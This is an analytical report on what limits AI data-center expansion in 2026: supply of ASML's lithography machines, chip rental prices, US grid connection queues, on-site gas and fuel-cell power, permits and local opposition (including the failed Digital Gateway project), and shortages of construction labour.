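Nearly every new fab for advanced processors or memory needs machines from the Dutch company ASML. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto a light-sensitive wafer, one layer at a time, in a process called photolithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes EUV machines for commercial chip production.

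ASML (2026) said in July that it could make about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It planned to make 30% more in 2027, or about 85, and was investigating another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110. In October it said that even this would not fully meet demand in either year (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*).

A customer that offers to buy EUV machines for SK Hynix helps SK Hynix, but doesn't add to the world's supply of memory and processors unless ASML also builds more machines. While ASML's output falls short of demand, an extra machine for one chipmaker means a delay for another. Processor and memory makers compete for the same machines, so a bigger memory expansion can slow a processor expansion.

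Like the memory makers, ASML has to spend before it knows what demand will be. It must expand its factories, hire staff and order parts well before it delivers the machines. Nordqvist's *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (2026) notes that customers can still revise their forecasts and that trade restrictions may change in the meantime. Some customers have asked about machines for 2029 and 2030, but not all of them have placed orders.

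Upgrading existing machines is the faster way to increase output. It doesn't require a new building, though the rest of the fab must be able to keep up. ASML's sales from servicing and upgrades rose from €2.49 billion in the first quarter to €3.29 billion in the third.

A single new fab takes longer to build than its machines, because the building comes first. But when all the chipmakers expand at once, ASML's output is the slowest part of the supply chain to grow. If the number of chips could grow only 30% a year, like ASML's output, and each new chip were 44% faster, as Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 forecast, total computing power would grow about 1.9-fold a year. It is growing faster than that now, but growth should slow to roughly that rate once AI chip designers can no longer take wafers from other buyers.

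### Growth in supply and the price of renting chips

The computing power of AI chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles every nine months. This figure does not yet include Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had started shipping them but had recorded no sales of them by the end of July, so growth may pick up when those sales appear. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing power in use tripled in 2025.

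H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic, so they understate some of the improvement. The capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents therefore also understate memory's value to developers and the harm a memory shortage does.

Rental prices show how buyers value this growing supply. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, announced in September that it would raise its prices from October, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The table compares its prices with three later measures, in dollars per chip per hour:

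| Measure, 2026 | H100 | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius list price, September | 3.85 | 7.15 | 7.85 |
| Nebius list price, from October 1 | 4.50 | 8.50 | 9.50 |
| Median advertised price, October 12 to 18 | 3.53 | – | – |
| Index of actual deals, mid-October | 2.74 | – | – |
| Implied price, November 28 | – | 9.52 | 10.85 |

Nebius raised its rental prices by 17 to 21% for chips and about 41% for ordinary server memory, so the memory shortage had reached people renting computers too. The H100 was several years old by then, and an old chip becomes more expensive to rent only if buyers cannot get enough newer ones.

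The two October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was 29% above the price in deals, so list prices overstate what many customers pay. In late November, the implied rental price of a B200 rose 4.7% in a week while the B300's fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

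The 30 to 40% fall in rents on multi-year server contracts came around the same time. These measures cover different chips and contract lengths, so no single figure describes the rental market. The falls in late 2026 do not show that the shortage of chip parts has ended, because construction delays, tight credit or export restrictions can create a surplus of finished servers while memory makers are still turning customers away.

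### Verdicts for chips

| | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | Buyable now, by renting chips or outbidding others | Buyable now for most firms, especially with long-term contracts | Buyable now for a small buyer; for the largest, the same as the industry |
| The industry | Reallocated, not expanded, except for packaging | Buyable after a wait, in part | Buyable after a wait |

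Chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year, mostly because of fabs and machines that companies ordered earlier and better chip designs. Spending more today would therefore add little to the industry's total supply within a year. A buyer who doubled its offer would get chips sooner, but mostly by taking them from other buyers. Packaging is the exception, because TSMC has roughly doubled capacity in a single year, although demand has since caught up.

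Within three years, extra money can pay for faster lithography machines, converted production lines and more equipment in buildings already under construction, but ASML's output limits how much these can increase production. Within five years, it can also pay for expanding ASML and building some new fabs, though a memory fab on a new site would probably open slightly later. The companies that could build one must therefore decide now whether they expect enough demand in the 2030s to justify it.

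## Electricity: grid connections, turbines and on-site power

A company that has reserved factory capacity can get AI chips within months but may wait years for the electricity to run them. The American grid matters most because the United States hosted about 75% of AI supercomputing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI research reported in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

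### Four kinds of power shortage

A company that says it is short of power may lack any of four things.

The US has plenty of natural gas but too few power plants that grid operators can rely on when demand peaks. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the country adds barely 15 GW of such capacity a year. Solar farms and batteries each add more than 20 GW of nominal capacity a year, but operators count little of it as reliable because all the solar farms in a region lose sunlight at the same time and a four-hour battery cannot cover a longer shortage. The study also found too few gas plants in advanced construction to add even 10 GW a year in 2026 or 2027.

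A power project may lack gas turbines, which burn gas to spin a generator, or transformers, which change the voltage so that electricity can travel along high-voltage lines and then run ordinary equipment. The wait for either one has grown from about 18 months to three to four years, which stretches the development of a gas plant from about two years to at least four.

When long-distance transmission lines are full, grid operators have to run expensive local plants while cheaper ones elsewhere stand idle. Congestion and similar inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion in 2023, 45% more than the year before, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think new long-distance lines take too long to build to help the current AI buildout, and they don't expect a construction boom until the 2030s.

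Or it may lack interconnection, meaning the studies, upgrades and contracts that a power plant or large user needs to connect to the grid.

### How a power plant connects

The developer of a new plant applies to the organization that runs the regional grid. Engineers there simulate power flow at peak demand, look for equipment the new plant would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading it. If the developer wants to continue, the engineers work out the physical connection and give another quote. The two sides then sign an interconnection agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades.

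Grid operators have traditionally studied connection requests in order of arrival and charged very little for a place in the queue. Developers therefore file speculative requests, or ask to connect the same project in several places. When one of them withdraws, engineers may have to redo the studies for projects further back, because those studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. Works in Progress describes a 242-megawatt (MW) wind farm whose share of the upgrade costs rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after it had started operating. Many operators now study projects in groups, which reduces repeat work.

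Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025) compiles data every year from grid operators and utilities on requests to connect to the grid. The next edition, which the American Public Power Association summarized in July 2026, counted 2,061 GW of power plants and storage waiting at the end of 2025, 10% less than a year earlier. Most of that capacity will never be built. Of the capacity in requests made from 2000 to 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025 and 75% had been withdrawn. Developers typically waited well over three years for a connection agreement and more than five years to start operating.

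Power plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 4.8 years in the grid connection queue, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). Over the same six months, gas capacity in the queue rose from 247 to 305 GW.

Offering more money does little to move a project up this queue, because operators do not sell places. Works in Progress proposes auctioning a limited number of faster studies. Several operators have created fast tracks but choose projects for them by administrative criteria. Texas lets a plant connect before the upgrades are finished, provided it shuts down when the lines are full.

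### How a data center connects

A data center developer usually applies to the local utility, which studies whether its lines, substations and power supply can serve the new site at peak demand. If they can't, the utility orders transformers and high-voltage breakers, and sometimes has to reinforce the wider network. It then supplies power in stages as the equipment arrives.

Utilities worry about paying for equipment that a canceled project would leave unused, so they increasingly ask developers for large deposits, bank guarantees, or contracts that require payment whether or not the site uses the power. Developers get less protection against delays by the utility. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a utility agrees to supply 500 MW in 2027 and later says it cannot deliver until 2029, often without paying any penalty.

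Berkeley Lab's waiting times cover only power plants, and waits for large electricity users vary widely by location. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* gives waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

In Texas, it is hard to tell how much of the connection queue is real demand. In April 2026 the state's grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the grid's record demand. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classed 311 GW of this as phantom demand. A state law now requires applicants to show that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept supply cuts during emergencies. Speculative requests slowed after it took effect.

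### Expensive power or a year's delay

A 1 GW site running at full power all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs about $0.53 billion at $60 per megawatt-hour. Chips, buildings and other expenses make up about $7.9 billion of the $8.5 billion annual cost in Epoch AI's gigawatt model.

Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that a gigawatt of datacenter capacity used to sell access to leading models can bring in $100 billion a year, with at least 90% left after direct costs.

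| For a 1 GW site | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| A year of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour | 0.53 |
| A year of electricity at $180 per megawatt-hour | 1.58 |
| Extra cost of paying triple for a year | 1.05 |
| A year of finished chips and buildings standing idle | about 7.9 |
| A year of lost profit, on Holbrook and colleagues' estimate | about 90 |

A company with idle chips could pay triple for power for more than seven years and still spend less than one year of waiting would cost.

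If the company hasn't bought the chips yet, a delay costs it only the profit it would have made. The $90 billion figure is close to an upper limit because it assumes that customers buy all the capacity at current prices, while developers also use chips for training and experiments, which bring in no revenue at the time. But the conclusion holds at a much lower figure. If the company can start now by paying triple for power until a grid connection arrives, each year gained is worth paying for as long as the site earns more than about $9.6 billion a year, the normal annual cost plus the extra $1.05 billion. If it had to pay triple for five years to start one year earlier, the site would need to earn about $13.8 billion in that extra year. A company that rents out chips on thin margins might not manage that, but a leading AI developer probably would.

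### Ways around the grid

On-site power means generating electricity at the data center. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of a plant for a 1 GW site at about $5 billion, on top of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the data center itself. SemiAnalysis noted in December 2025 that the electricity is also often much more expensive than grid power. Buyers had still placed binding orders for 75 GW of on-site generating equipment for AI by September 2026, about 20 GW of it in the second quarter. Only about 3 GW of computing equipment will run on such power by the end of the year.

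**Gas turbines.** The largest turbines produce around 400 MW each. GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract in July and was taking reservations for 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). Jaffe (2026) gives backlogs of 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large turbines. These figures are worldwide, and much of the equipment will go to utilities.

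GE Vernova shipped 3 GW of gas turbines in a quarter in which it signed 20 GW of new orders and reservations. It planned to raise output to 20 GW a year by the third quarter of 2026, but even at that rate its backlog would take nearly six years to clear. In October 2025 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, did not yet see a reason to expand further, according to Utility Dive. Like memory makers, turbine makers risk building factories for demand that may not last. Strazik also accepted an analyst's estimate of about $2,500 per kilowatt ($2.5 billion per gigawatt) for US gas turbine orders as a fair picture of the market. Orders later slowed but remained strong, according to Industrial Info Resources' *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders*.

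A buyer can get a turbine sooner by taking over another customer's place in line. In the clearest public case, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% including all costs, for delivery within a couple of years instead of about five. Such deals move turbines from one customer to another. Some sellers never had a site for the turbines they ordered, so the backlog overstates demand by an unknown amount.

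Reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines, produce between 0.5 and 20 MW each. Utilities buy fewer engines than turbines, so data centers face less competition for them, and engine makers are expanding faster. INNIO plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030, and Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Most buyers of on-site power want to start in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's 1.4 GW site in Shackelford County, Texas, will use more than 500 engines of 4.25 MW each, or over 2.1 GW in total. The extra capacity will power the cooling and cover for engines that are out of service. Engines need regular overhauls, the first after roughly two and a half years of running.

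**Fuel cells** make electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, without burning it, so they emit much less pollution and can get air permits more easily. Bloom Energy has received almost all the orders, 3.8 GW. Nebius chose 328 MW of its fuel cells for a data center, partly because it could install them sooner than the combustion equipment it had planned. Fuel cells respond slowly to sudden changes in load, so they need large banks of supercapacitors, which store and release electricity quickly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a 2.45 GW project in New Mexico would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, compared with 58 MW for the largest precedent.

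Batteries don't generate electricity, but they smooth out the rapid swings in power use that AI training causes and can carry a site through short peaks. Running a site on solar panels and batteries alone is harder because ordinary safety equipment may fail to cut the power during a short circuit. That equipment detects the fault from a surge in current. Engines and turbines produce five to ten times their normal current in a short circuit, while batteries produce at most about twice theirs.

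**Existing and reopened plants.** In 2024 the power company Constellation agreed to restart an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft. It planned to reopen the reactor in 2028 at a cost of about $1.6 billion. This is cheaper per gigawatt than a new gas plant, but few retired reactors are intact enough to restart. More often, developers build next to a plant that is already running. Amazon has a 20-year agreement for 1,200 MW beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant in Texas, though it will reach the full amount only by 2032. Such deals divert power from the grid. In two of them, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, required the plants to return their full output to the grid within 30 minutes if it asked. The data centers would then have to cut their use or switch to backup power.

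**Cutting use at peak times.** Grids have spare capacity for most of the year, so a data center that agrees to reduce its demand in the tightest hours can use lines that would otherwise be off limits. Under new Texas rules, a 150 MW site might connect at full size and drop to 100 MW when the grid operator asks. The chips and buildings of a 1 GW site cost about $7.9 billion a year, or $0.9 million an hour, so leaving them idle for 100 hours would cost about $90 million, or 1% of the annual total. Batteries or backup generators could reduce that loss. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think such agreements could free tens of gigawatts across the country, but expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow adoption.

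Turbines, engines and fuel cells need a gas supply. In Texas, a developer can often build its own pipeline with approval from a single state agency, and one developer plans a 31-mile extension for $120 million. Building a pipeline takes longer elsewhere. A 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana, which will serve the power plants behind Meta's Hyperion campus, should take 19 months from its federal application to first gas.

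### Colossus in 122 days

xAI's first Colossus data center in Memphis is the best-known case of a company buying its way past the grid. According to Galileo Research (2026), xAI installed 100,000 chips there in 122 days. It opened in 2024, and the company said it would double the number of chips within months.

A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips needs about 170 MW at peak, or 1,700 watts per chip. When xAI's site opened, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, enough for about 4,700 chips. xAI rented mobile gas generators instead of waiting for a larger connection, and eventually installed 422 MW of turbines, according to Works in Progress. It planned to move to grid power once the utility had upgraded its lines and to keep the generators for emergencies.

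During training, thousands of chips start and stop calculating at the same moment, which made power demand at xAI's site jump by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. Swings like these wear out the shafts that connect turbines to generators, so xAI added 150 MW of Tesla batteries to absorb the swings.

Colossus shows that a determined buyer could get several hundred megawatts in a few months in 2024, but it is a weak guide to what others can do. xAI moved into a former Electrolux appliance factory, so it didn't have to put up a building. It also rented mobile turbines, which were in limited supply, before most other AI companies wanted them. Local regulators tolerated the turbines, as the section on permits discusses. Even so, xAI has repeated the approach on a larger scale. Quartz (2026) reported in May that xAI was aiming to bring Colossus 2 to 1 GW in 12 months, the fastest schedule of the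 five gigawatt sites that Epoch AI expected to open in 2026.

### Will power stop American growth?

Those who think so point to the grid. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that national spare capacity, after allowing for peak demand and required reserves, is already close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, bought about 6.6 GW less capacity than it needed for 2027–28. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies describes a "mismatch in timing" between technology companies and utilities (Osmonbekov, 2026, *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*). He expects data centers to wait years for full service or to accept connections that the utility can interrupt. He does not expect widespread blackouts, because utilities generally refuse customers they cannot serve reliably.

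Holbrook and colleagues agree that the grid can't keep up, but think AI companies will pay for their own supply. They note that 22 manufacturers have won data center orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid power, up from 12 a year earlier. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, had also argued that on-site generation was the most practical way to power 5 GW sites.

The two sides disagree about how fast on-site power can grow. SemiAnalysis, which sells its energy forecasts to companies and investors in this market, expects the US to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW in 2030. By then, the grid may be adding a little over 20 GW of dependable capacity a year, which factories and households also need. Data centers would have to get more than 60 GW a year from other sources, three times GE Vernova's planned annual output for the whole world. Engines and fuel cells can fill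 part of the gap, but only if many manufacturers expand on schedule and someone builds the pipelines.

If only half of that on-site power arrived, data center construction in 2030 would still be more than twice the 2026 level. Power shortages are therefore more likely to slow American growth and push sites toward places like Texas than to stop growth altogether.

### What happened in 2026

In February the research firm Sightline Climate predicted that power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition would delay 30 to 50% of the large data centers due to open in 2026. Latitude Media (2026) reported that only 5 GW of the 16 GW planned worldwide was under construction, and that a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed a power source. In 2025, 26% of projects were late.

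Knuhtsen and colleagues disputed the widely repeated claim that half of American data center capacity would be late or canceled. They argued that the claim relied on press releases, including some from developers with no customer and no equipment on order. Satellite images showed that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, the group's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that the big companies build themselves and by less than 5% for sites they lease.

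Both can be right, because Sightline counted announced projects and Knuhtsen and colleagues counted likely ones. Announced opening dates are unreliable, but that doesn't mean total construction is falling. Predictions of widespread delay have continued. In September, Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60% of projects would miss the one- to two-year schedules that companies want. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that only 50 to 60% of planned capacity will come online.

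Power problems have caused some delays. OpenAI had to postpone a $20 billion data center near the Georgia coast after a utility problem, according to Skibell (2026), in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*. The site would use three times as much electricity as Atlanta.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, another site for OpenAI, has money, a customer and a choice of generators, but it lacks gas because it could not buy a pipeline on its own schedule. Its supplier had agreed to open a new pipeline by August 15, 2026, but did not have an approved route by then. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues did not expect power there until 2029. By September, Holbrook and colleagues expected first gas in April or May 2027 and full operation in mid-2028, if several remaining obstacles were cleared.

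Other delays had little to do with electricity. Nebius opened the first 50 MW of its New Jersey site months late because suppliers delivered late and installing the electrical and cooling equipment took longer than planned. Bad weather and a redesign held up a Core Scientific site in Texas.

### Verdicts for electricity

| | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
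| One firm | Buyable now for a few hundred megawatts, with on-site generators or a site that already has a connection | Buyable after a wait, even at gigawatt scale | Buyable after a wait, often including a grid connection |
| The industry | Mostly reallocated, not expanded | Buyable after a wait, mainly through engines and fuel cells | Buyable after a wait, except for long transmission lines |

Extra money cannot add many machines across the industry within a year, because factories have already sold most of what they will make. The main exception is cutting electricity use at peak times, which needs little new equipment and could expand the usable supply within months if utilities and regulators agreed.

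Within three years, engine and fuel cell makers can expand, and developers can build pipelines where the rules allow. Within five years, new turbine factories and large gas plants can also add supply, if someone orders them soon. Money still cannot buy long transmission lines in that time, because they depend on planners, regulators and landowners along the whole route.

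## Permits, local consent and construction workers

A developer can avoid waiting for a grid connection by using on-site generators, but still needs permission to build and enough electricians to wire the site.

### Which permissions a site needs

The United States has no single license for data centers. A developer applies to several bodies, depending on the land and the source of power:

| Permission | Who decides | When a site needs it | Usual time |
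|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Almost everywhere, though most Texas counties have no zoning power | A few months where the rules already allow data centers; a year or more for a rezoning |
| Air permit | State or local air agency, under federal law | For backup generators or an on-site power plant | Months for small sources; up to a year after a complete application for major ones |
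| Water permits | Usually a state agency for discharges; the Army Corps of Engineers for filling wetlands | For discharges into rivers, or building on wetlands | About two months for wetlands under a general permit; often a year or more for an individual one |
| Environmental review | The federal agency involved | When the project uses federal land or money, or needs certain federal permits | By law, one year for a short assessment and two for a full study, though agencies can extend both |

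Where local rules already allow data centers, the developer mainly needs county staff to approve its site plan. Elsewhere, the elected board has to hold a public hearing and vote on rezoning the land. The board may first have to amend the comprehensive plan, which sets out where the county wants housing, industry and open land.

Backup generators usually qualify for the lighter air rules. A gas plant that runs all year may count as a major source, which for most equipment means it could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The owner of a major source must model its effect on the surrounding air and install strict pollution controls. In regions that violate federal air standards, the threshold is lower and the owner must also pay for emission cuts elsewhere.

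xAI avoided this wait in Memphis. The county health department treated its first turbines as temporary equipment that could run for almost a year without an air permit. It approved a permit for 15 turbines in July 2025, about a year after the data center opened, by which time the civil rights organization NAACP had threatened to sue. Another company can't count on regulators being so lenient.

A developer can prepare its air, water and wetlands applications while the county considers a rezoning. If everything goes smoothly, permitting takes only as long as the slowest item, so a site on suitable land could have its permits in a year or so. But if the county board demands a different layout, the engineers may have to redo the air model. Some steps can't overlap, though, because the Army Corps must finish its environmental review before it can issue an individual wetlands permit, and opponents'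 lawsuits usually come after an approval.

### The Digital Gateway project

QTS, a data center operator owned by the investment firm Blackstone, had plenty of money and the county's approval but still lost its Digital Gateway project. The project would have put 22 million square feet of data centers in Prince William County, Virginia, beside the Civil War battlefield at Manassas. A second operator, Compass Datacenters, planned to build part of it. All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026) describes a site of roughly 2,100 acres with as many as 37 buildings, some up to 100 feet tall. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council estimated that the project would need 3 to 6 GW of power.

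| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Landowners interested in selling approach members of the county board |
| July 2021 | The board starts the process of amending its comprehensive plan |
| November 2022 | The board adopts the amendment |
| December 2023 | The board approves the rezonings after a 27-hour meeting |
| August 2025 | A circuit court judge voids the rezonings |
| March 2026 | The Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously upholds that ruling |
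| April 2026 | The county and Compass drop their appeals |
| July 2026 | QTS withdraws its appeal to the Virginia Supreme Court and ends the project |

The approvals took 29 months, and the developers then spent another 31 months trying to keep them.

The plaintiffs were the Oak Valley Homeowners Association, the American Battlefield Trust and local residents, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026). Opponents objected to large buildings beside the battlefield, the loss of open land, construction traffic, and the planned 14 substations and high-voltage lines. The courts ruled on the narrower ground that the county had not met the public notice requirements in state law and its own ordinance before it voted. Uko (2026), in *Blackstone-owned QTS abandons planned world’s largest data center campus*, calls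 this a "newspaper-notice technicality".

In principle, the county could easily have fixed the mistake by advertising the hearing properly and voting again, because the appeals court left the amended comprehensive plan in place. But by then voters had removed the board members who supported the project. Betsy Merritt of the National Trust for Historic Preservation told Northern Virginia Magazine that the new board would have refused it, and called public opposition "ultimately what killed the project itself". The lawsuit mattered just as much, since without it the old board's approval would probably have survived the election. Five days after QTS gave up, the new board rejected another data center campus nearby, according to Potomac Local News' *Prince William Board Rejects Dulles South Data Center Proposal in Gainesville* (2026).

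### How much local opposition has stopped

The most widely cited count comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* found that local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Data Center Watch counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The two quarters total 120 projects and $198 billion, but a project blocked or delayed in both may be counted twice.

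These sums are hard to convert into gigawatts. Supporters of the Digital Gateway projected $5 billion to $20 billion of investment for a site that might have needed 3 to 6 GW. That is far less per gigawatt than Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion, so announced values may leave out the chips. Some of the blocked projects might have failed anyway. Almost half of the planned American capacity belongs to first-time developers, according to a Bloomberg column that The Week's *Data centers* (2026) summarizes.

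Many local governments have gone further and adopted a moratorium, which pauses all new data centers for a set time, or a permanent ban. The available counts support only a rough total of about 500. As of June, most of the measures enacted since 2023 had been enacted in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). In October, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reported just under 500. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide* had already reported more than 500 in August, so the trackers evidently count different things.

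Some counties adopt data center moratoriums before any developer arrives. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas, where officials cited the local water supply.

New York is the only state with a statewide moratorium on new data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul's July 14 order halts those that need more than 50 MW, for up to a year. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) notes that more than 12 GW of large projects, including data centers, were seeking grid connections in the state. Maine's legislature passed an 18-month pause on sites above 20 MW, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it after lawmakers refused to exempt a project in the town of Jay.

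So far the moratoria have delayed little construction. About 21 GW of planned data centers are in areas with moratoria, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Maya Barkin of SemiAnalysis checked each project and expects delays to only three, totaling about 2.3 GW, or 6% of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in 2027. In most other cases the moratorium doesn't cover the site or the relevant permit, or it doesn't affect the schedule.

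Barkin's estimate leaves out a pause on environmental permits in Texas, and it covers only moratoria, while Data Center Watch includes delays from lawsuits and failed rezonings. Barkin's estimate also can't include projects that developers never propose because they expect a refusal. Most sites due in 2027 needed approval before the 2026 wave of restrictions, so any larger effect would probably appear from 2028. Data Center Watch sells reports on political risk, so, like SemiAnalysis, it has a commercial interest in the subject.

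### Paying, moving and going abroad

Money works best when officials are undecided or fear a lawsuit. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board refused to rezone farmland for a data center that Related Digital is developing for Oracle and OpenAI. The developer sued, and the township settled in 2025 in return for about $14 million toward fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund. The $16 billion project is now under construction, and the payments come to less than 0.1% of its cost. The threat of an expensive court case probably mattered as much as the money.

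Prince William County had far more money at stake. Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board when it approved the Digital Gateway, said the county's projected data center revenue had grown from about $65 million in fiscal year 2020 to about $550 million in fiscal year 2027. Voters removed the project's supporters anyway. Neighbors of a site put up with its noise and power lines but share the tax revenue with the whole county.

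Financial incentives can also cause resentment. Virginia exempts data centers from sales tax, at a cost of nearly $2 billion a year. In 2026, Democrats in the state senate tried to end or phase out the exemption, arguing that it mainly benefits large companies while other customers' electricity costs rise. The dispute contributed to a budget impasse. Data Center Watch also reports that undisclosed terms and nondisclosure agreements have led some states to restrict such agreements.

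Paying for grid upgrades addresses complaints about electricity bills but not objections to the buildings themselves. New York's policy package requires large developers to contribute to upgrades but also keeps the moratorium in place. Once every developer has to pay, paying no longer gives any of them an advantage.

The remaining option is to build elsewhere. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told Northern Virginia Magazine that limited power and local opposition are pushing investment inland, toward Texas and the Midwest. But data centers have met opposition there too. Chang reports that the restrictions are most common in the Midwest and South. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring Minnesota town.

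Texas shows how quickly a state that welcomes data centers can start to restrict them. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on grid connections for data centers while ERCOT audited them. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large projects faced possible delays, though many others fell outside the order. In September he extended the pause to environmental permits, according to Cobler's *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (2026). Enforcement was loose, and Baddour's *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (2026) reports that two advocacy groups found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after a moratorium began.

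Abbott lost his reelection in November, and regulators resumed their reviews that month, according to Foxhall's *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (2026). They soon approved a major permit for SpaceX. But Focal News' *Texas Resumes Data Center Permits After Abbott's Pause* (2026) reports that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a new moratorium when she takes office in January. A developer choosing a Texas site today can't be sure what the rules will be in two months.

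Building abroad carries similar risks. Google halted work on two data centers in Finland after local protests led to an environmental review. Generating power on site can require another regulator's approval. New Mexico officials blocked the pipeline that Oracle's Project Jupiter was waiting for, and Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a contractual claim that events beyond its control may prevent it from meeting its obligations.

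### Electricians and other skilled trades

A data center needs electricians to install its transformers, switchgear and cables, and pipefitters to install its cooling. Killian (2026) warns in *AI data center boom hits a human bottleneck* that a critical shortage of skilled workers could slow construction despite billions in funding. The trade group Associated Builders and Contractors estimated in January 2026 that American construction needed about 349,000 additional workers that year. Like other national estimates, this figure covers the whole building industry, so it is a weak guide to the shortage at data centers. The group's members hire these workers, so it has an interest in drawing attention to a shortage.

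Electricians typically train for four or five years as apprentices, working about 2,000 hours a year under supervision and attending classes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put their median pay at about $62,000 in 2024 and expected about 81,000 openings a year over the following decade, many of them to replace people who retire or change jobs. Data center contractors often pay well above the median, with overtime and travel allowances.

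AI companies can easily afford to pay construction workers more. If a 1 GW site employs 5,000 people for two years at $120,000 a year each, their pay comes to $1.2 billion, or about 3% of the site's $38 billion cost. Doubling it would add another $1.2 billion, about what it costs to leave the finished chips and buildings idle for eight weeks. Doubling pay is therefore worthwhile if the developer expects it to speed up construction by more than eight weeks.

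Most of the workers who accept a developer's offer will come from other projects. If 300 electricians leave Ohio for a site in Texas, the country has no more electricians than before. The projects that lose workers may be substations, power plants or chip factories, which AI companies also need. A developer that hires away its utility's contractors could delay its own grid connection.

Three things do ease the labor shortage. Crews can work longer hours immediately, though tired workers make more mistakes. Manufacturers can assemble electrical rooms in factories, which reduces the work on site. Contractors can take on more apprentices, who do useful work from the start but need experienced electricians to supervise them. Someone who begins an apprenticeship now will qualify around 2031 and, like the owner of a new memory factory, risks the boom ending.

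It is less clear that labor is the scarcest input today. Reports of delays usually list worker shortages alongside missing turbines, grid limits and slow permits, without measuring how much delay each causes. CoreWeave's faster chip installation suggests better organization can still save a lot of labor.

### Verdicts for permission and labor

| | After one year | After three years | After five years |
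|---|---|---|---|
| Permission, one firm | Buyable now only by taking over a site with approvals | Buyable after a wait, by applying in several places; not for sale at a particular site | The same |
| Permission, the industry | Not for sale | Not for sale | Not for sale |
| Labor, one firm | Buyable now, by outbidding other builders | Buyable now | Buyable now |
| Labor, the industry | Mostly reallocated, not expanded | Buyable after a wait, in part | Buyable after a wait |

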